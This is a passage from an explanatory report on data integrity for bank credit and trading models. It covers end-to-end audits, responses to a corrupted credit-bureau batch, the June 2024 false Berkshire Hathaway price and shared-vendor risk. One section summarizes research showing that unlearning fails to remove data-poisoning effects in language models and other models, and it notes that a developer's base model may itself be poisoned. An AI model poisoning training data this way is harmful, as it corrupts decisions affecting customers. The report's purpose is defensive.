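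Coverage is weakest for data that suppliers hold. Crisanto and colleagues recommend that supervisors consider asking for more transparency about this data, which suggests that few do so clearly now. A bank that waits for a rule may have no lineage records from its suppliers when it needs them, so it should require these records in its contracts.

### Auditing one decision from end to end

An auditor can test many of these arrangements by following a single decision. The auditor should choose it at random from the full list of decisions, because a team that picks the example will probably pick a well-documented one. Suppose the auditor draws a credit card application that scoring model 7 refused on 17 March 2026, using the bureau's March batch.

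| Step | What a failure shows |
|---|---|
| 1. Find the saved inputs and the model version | The bank can't explain the refusal |
| 2. Run the model again on those inputs | If the score differs, the bank saved the wrong inputs, model or settings |
| 3. Trace the inputs and the model's training data back to their suppliers | Someone handled the data without recording it |
| 4. Recompute the hash of each stored file and compare it with the log | The file has changed since the bank logged it |
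| 5. Compare the log with the copies of its latest hash that the auditor received | Someone has rewritten the log |
| 6. Ask the bureau, and through it the lender, to confirm the customer's record | The record was false or out of date when it arrived |
| 7. Insert a marked error in a test environment and time its detection | The check is missing or too weak, or nobody acts on its alerts |

Some failures have innocent explanations. For example, a file may be missing because the law required the bank to delete it, but then the log should contain an entry for the deletion. The sixth step is easy to leave out because it depends on other companies, but without it, a debt that never existed could pass the whole audit.

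For the last step, the auditor uses a copy of the loading system that can't reach any live model but sends its alerts to the usual people. The auditor adds 500 artificial customers with incomes 100 times too high and a reserved code in their identifiers. The checks must ignore this code, or they would detect it instead of the error. Afterwards, a program deletes every record that contains the code, and the auditor confirms that none is left. Staff should know that such tests happen, but not when.

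The auditor should time each stage separately. Suppose the error goes in at 09:00, the nightly check flags it at 03:00 the next day, an engineer reads the alert at 10:30, and a manager authorized to block the batch does so at 14:00. The whole process takes 29 hours, during which the bank would decide about 240 applications. A faster check could save up to 18 of those hours. To save the other 11, the bank would need someone on duty overnight who is allowed to block a batch.

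One successful trace is weak evidence about the bank's other decisions. If 5% of decisions had incomplete records, tracing one decision at random would reveal the problem only one time in 20. The auditor needs 59 successful random traces to be 95% confident that the share of decisions with incomplete records is below 5%. Much of this work can run automatically, so an auditor could do the first five steps for all 59 decisions and the last two for only a few.

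The marked errors should also become harder to find with each audit. A bank that always tests with incomes 100 times too high doesn't learn whether its checks would catch an error of 10%.

### Responding to a corrupted batch

If the bureau reports in June that its March batch contained false debts, as in the earlier lineage search, the bank should respond in this order:

1. Stop using the batch and the models trained on it, and block further training. Keep the false files, because investigators will need them.
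2. Search the lineage records for every table, model and decision that the batch could have affected.
3. Fall back to a model and inputs from before the error, or to human decisions.
4. Obtain a corrected batch and check its signature, then run the tests that missed the error along with a new one that catches it.
5. Rebuild the training tables and retrain the affected models. Validators approve them as if they were new.
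6. Recalculate past decisions with correct data and contact the customers whose result changes.
7. Report to supervisors, customers and the vendor, starting as soon as the bank knows enough to warn them.

The person who stops a model shouldn't need proof of an attack. Wrongly stopping a credit model delays a few hundred applicants, while waiting for proof could take weeks. If a database fails its certificate check just before training, the NSA guidance recommends aborting the run, then auditing the whole database for changes.

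Scoring model 7 is a suitable fallback because the bank trained it before the March batch arrived. The bank still needs current credit files for the model to score, so it has to check that the bureau also removed the false debts from later batches. If no trustworthy files are available, people have to decide the applications. At 15 minutes each, 200 applications a day take 50 hours of work, which requires about seven full-time employees. A bank without seven trained people to spare should decide in advance which applications to postpone.

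To correct past decisions, the bank can invite refused applicants to apply again, but it usually can't cancel a loan it should have refused, so it has to set aside more money for possible losses. It also has to correct the "refused" entries in its records before they influence another model.

A firm may have to report an incident before it has finished investigating. Under DORA, it has to send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and at most 24 hours after learning of it. Crisanto and colleagues note that New York's financial regulator requires notice of a data breach within 72 hours. Under EU and UK data protection law, a security failure that leads to the alteration of personal data can count as a breach even if nobody copied any. An intruder who only adds false debts to credit files could therefore trigger the duty to report. A debt that a lender reported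 by mistake would not normally count as a breach.

### Whether unlearning can replace retraining

Retraining takes minutes for a small credit model but can take months and cost millions for a large language model. Unlearning methods are meant to avoid retraining by adjusting a finished model's parameters so that it behaves as if it had never learned from certain records.

These unlearning methods are not yet a reliable remedy for data poisoning. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested several on image classifiers and language models and found that they failed to remove the effects of three kinds of poisoning, even with a fairly large amount of computing. The researchers concluded that unlearning currently offers little advantage over retraining.

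A defender may also have found only some of the poisoned records. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) found that most unlearning methods work only if the defender has identified most of the poisoned records. Full retraining had the same weakness, because the model relearns the corruption from the poisoned records that remain. One method, which weakens the parameters that are unusually important for the known poisoned records, had limited success even when the defender had found only a small portion of the poisoned records.

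Provenance helps here because the bank doesn't have to recognize each poisoned record. If all of them came in the March batch, the bank can leave out that batch and retrain on the rest. It loses a month of sound data, but it also removes poisoned records that no test has found.

The bank could also split its training data into many groups and train a separate model on each, as in the certified defence described earlier. It would then need to retrain only the models whose groups contained a bad record, and the result would be the same as if the record had never been there. If 250 bad records are spread at random over 1,000 groups, they affect about 221 groups, so the bank avoids nearly four fifths of the retraining. A bad batch of a million records would affect all 1,000 groups, and the bank would have to retrain every model.

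The bank can discard its fine-tuned version of the operations assistant's model, return to the developer's original, and fine-tune that on corrected incident files. If the original model is poisoned, the bank can't retrain it and has to wait for the developer to fix it or switch to another model. If the developer offers an "unlearned" version, the bank should ask how it was tested. One good test is to plant a harmless marked behaviour during training, apply the unlearning method, and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

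### The false Berkshire Hathaway price of June 2024

On 3 June 2024, the Consolidated Tape Association was updating the software that selects which opening prices to display on its combined feed of US share prices. Shortly before 9:45 in New York, a fault began wrongly halting trading in about 40 stocks, according to Bloomberg's *Volatility Halts Hit Numerous NYSE-Listed Stocks in Error* (2024). Around 9:50, about a dozen trades in Berkshire Hathaway's class A shares appeared at $185.10, although the shares had closed at $627,400 on the previous trading day.

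The disruption lasted roughly 45 minutes and ended when the association switched to a backup data centre. The backup ran a different version of the software, which is presumably why it didn't have the same fault. If the association had updated both sites at once, the switch might not have helped. Backups can also cause problems. In January 2023, a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) employee left a backup system running by mistake, which led to large price swings in hundreds of shares the next time the market opened.

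NYSE announced that it would cancel all Berkshire trades between 9:50 and 9:51 at or below $603,718.30, about 3.8% under the last close. This covered the false trades, but not every trade they prompted. Some customers of the broker Interactive Brokers had seen the low price and placed buy orders while Berkshire was halted, and the orders were filled at over $600,000 a share when trading resumed. NYSE declined to cancel those trades, and Interactive Brokers later reported a loss of about $48 million.

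Some of these remedies have an equivalent for a model trained on that day's prices. The bank can stop the model, as the exchange can halt a share, and return to an older version if it kept one. But it can't cancel what the model learned from one minute of trading, because training mixes the effects of all the prices in the same parameters. It has to remove that minute's prices from the training data and train the model again.

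Even a single false price can matter a great deal. Suppose an engineer estimates how much the share usually moves in a minute with the formula

σ = √(Σ r² / n)

where r is the natural logarithm of each price divided by the one before, and n is the number of minutes. In a year of about 98,000 trading minutes with a true σ of 0.05%, one false price of $185.10 adds two values of r, −8.13 on the way down and +8.13 on the way back. The estimate rises to about 3.7%, 73 times too high. An agent that takes smaller positions in more volatile shares would almost stop trading Berkshire.

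A range check would easily find that price, but the mistaken halts are harder to spot in an archive. The records are accurate because the halts did happen, but no large price move caused them. A model that learns how shares behave around halts would treat them as ordinary examples. To exclude them, the bank needs a list of the affected shares and times from the exchange.

Cancelling the false trades also doesn't remove them from every copy of the data. A vendor may delete them from the history it sells, while the example bank's archive of the live feed still contains them. The bank should keep its copy, which proves what its agent read that day, and mark the false trades as it would any other false record.

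### When many firms share a vendor

If many banks use the same vendor, one bank's sound response to a failure does little for the others. The example bank may block a false price within a second, but agents at other firms can keep trading on it. Their orders then move the real price, and every vendor sends the example bank that new price as valid market data. In lending, one bank can correct a customer's false debt in its own system, but another bank may still refuse her a loan because of it.

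The Federal Reserve's guidance advises a bank to consider the combined risk when several of its models rely on the same data. A bank can do this for its own models, but it can't see which vendors its competitors use, so only a supervisor can assess the risk across the whole sector. Under DORA, European authorities have designated 19 technology providers as critical, so they can inspect those companies directly. The list includes the large cloud companies and the market data businesses of Bloomberg and the London Stock Exchange Group, but no credit bureau. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation has asked for comments on changing its technology examinations, partly because banks increasingly rely on outside providers, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

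Shared vendors also have one advantage, if their customers can warn each other. Suppose 50 banks buy the same corrupted file, and each has a 5% chance per day of noticing the error. A bank working alone would take 20 days on average to notice it. There is a 92% chance that at least one of the 50 notices on the first day, so with an immediate warning, all of them could usually stop using the file within a day or two. The advantage shrinks if the banks run the same checks, because they then tend to miss the same errors.

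A warning can be mistaken or malicious, so it should include the suspect file's hash and the evidence against the file. Each bank can then confirm that it has the same file and repeat the test before it acts. Banks also need to know which fallback vendors the others have named. If all 50 have named the same one, it may not be able to serve them all on the same morning, and any error in its data would also reach all 50.
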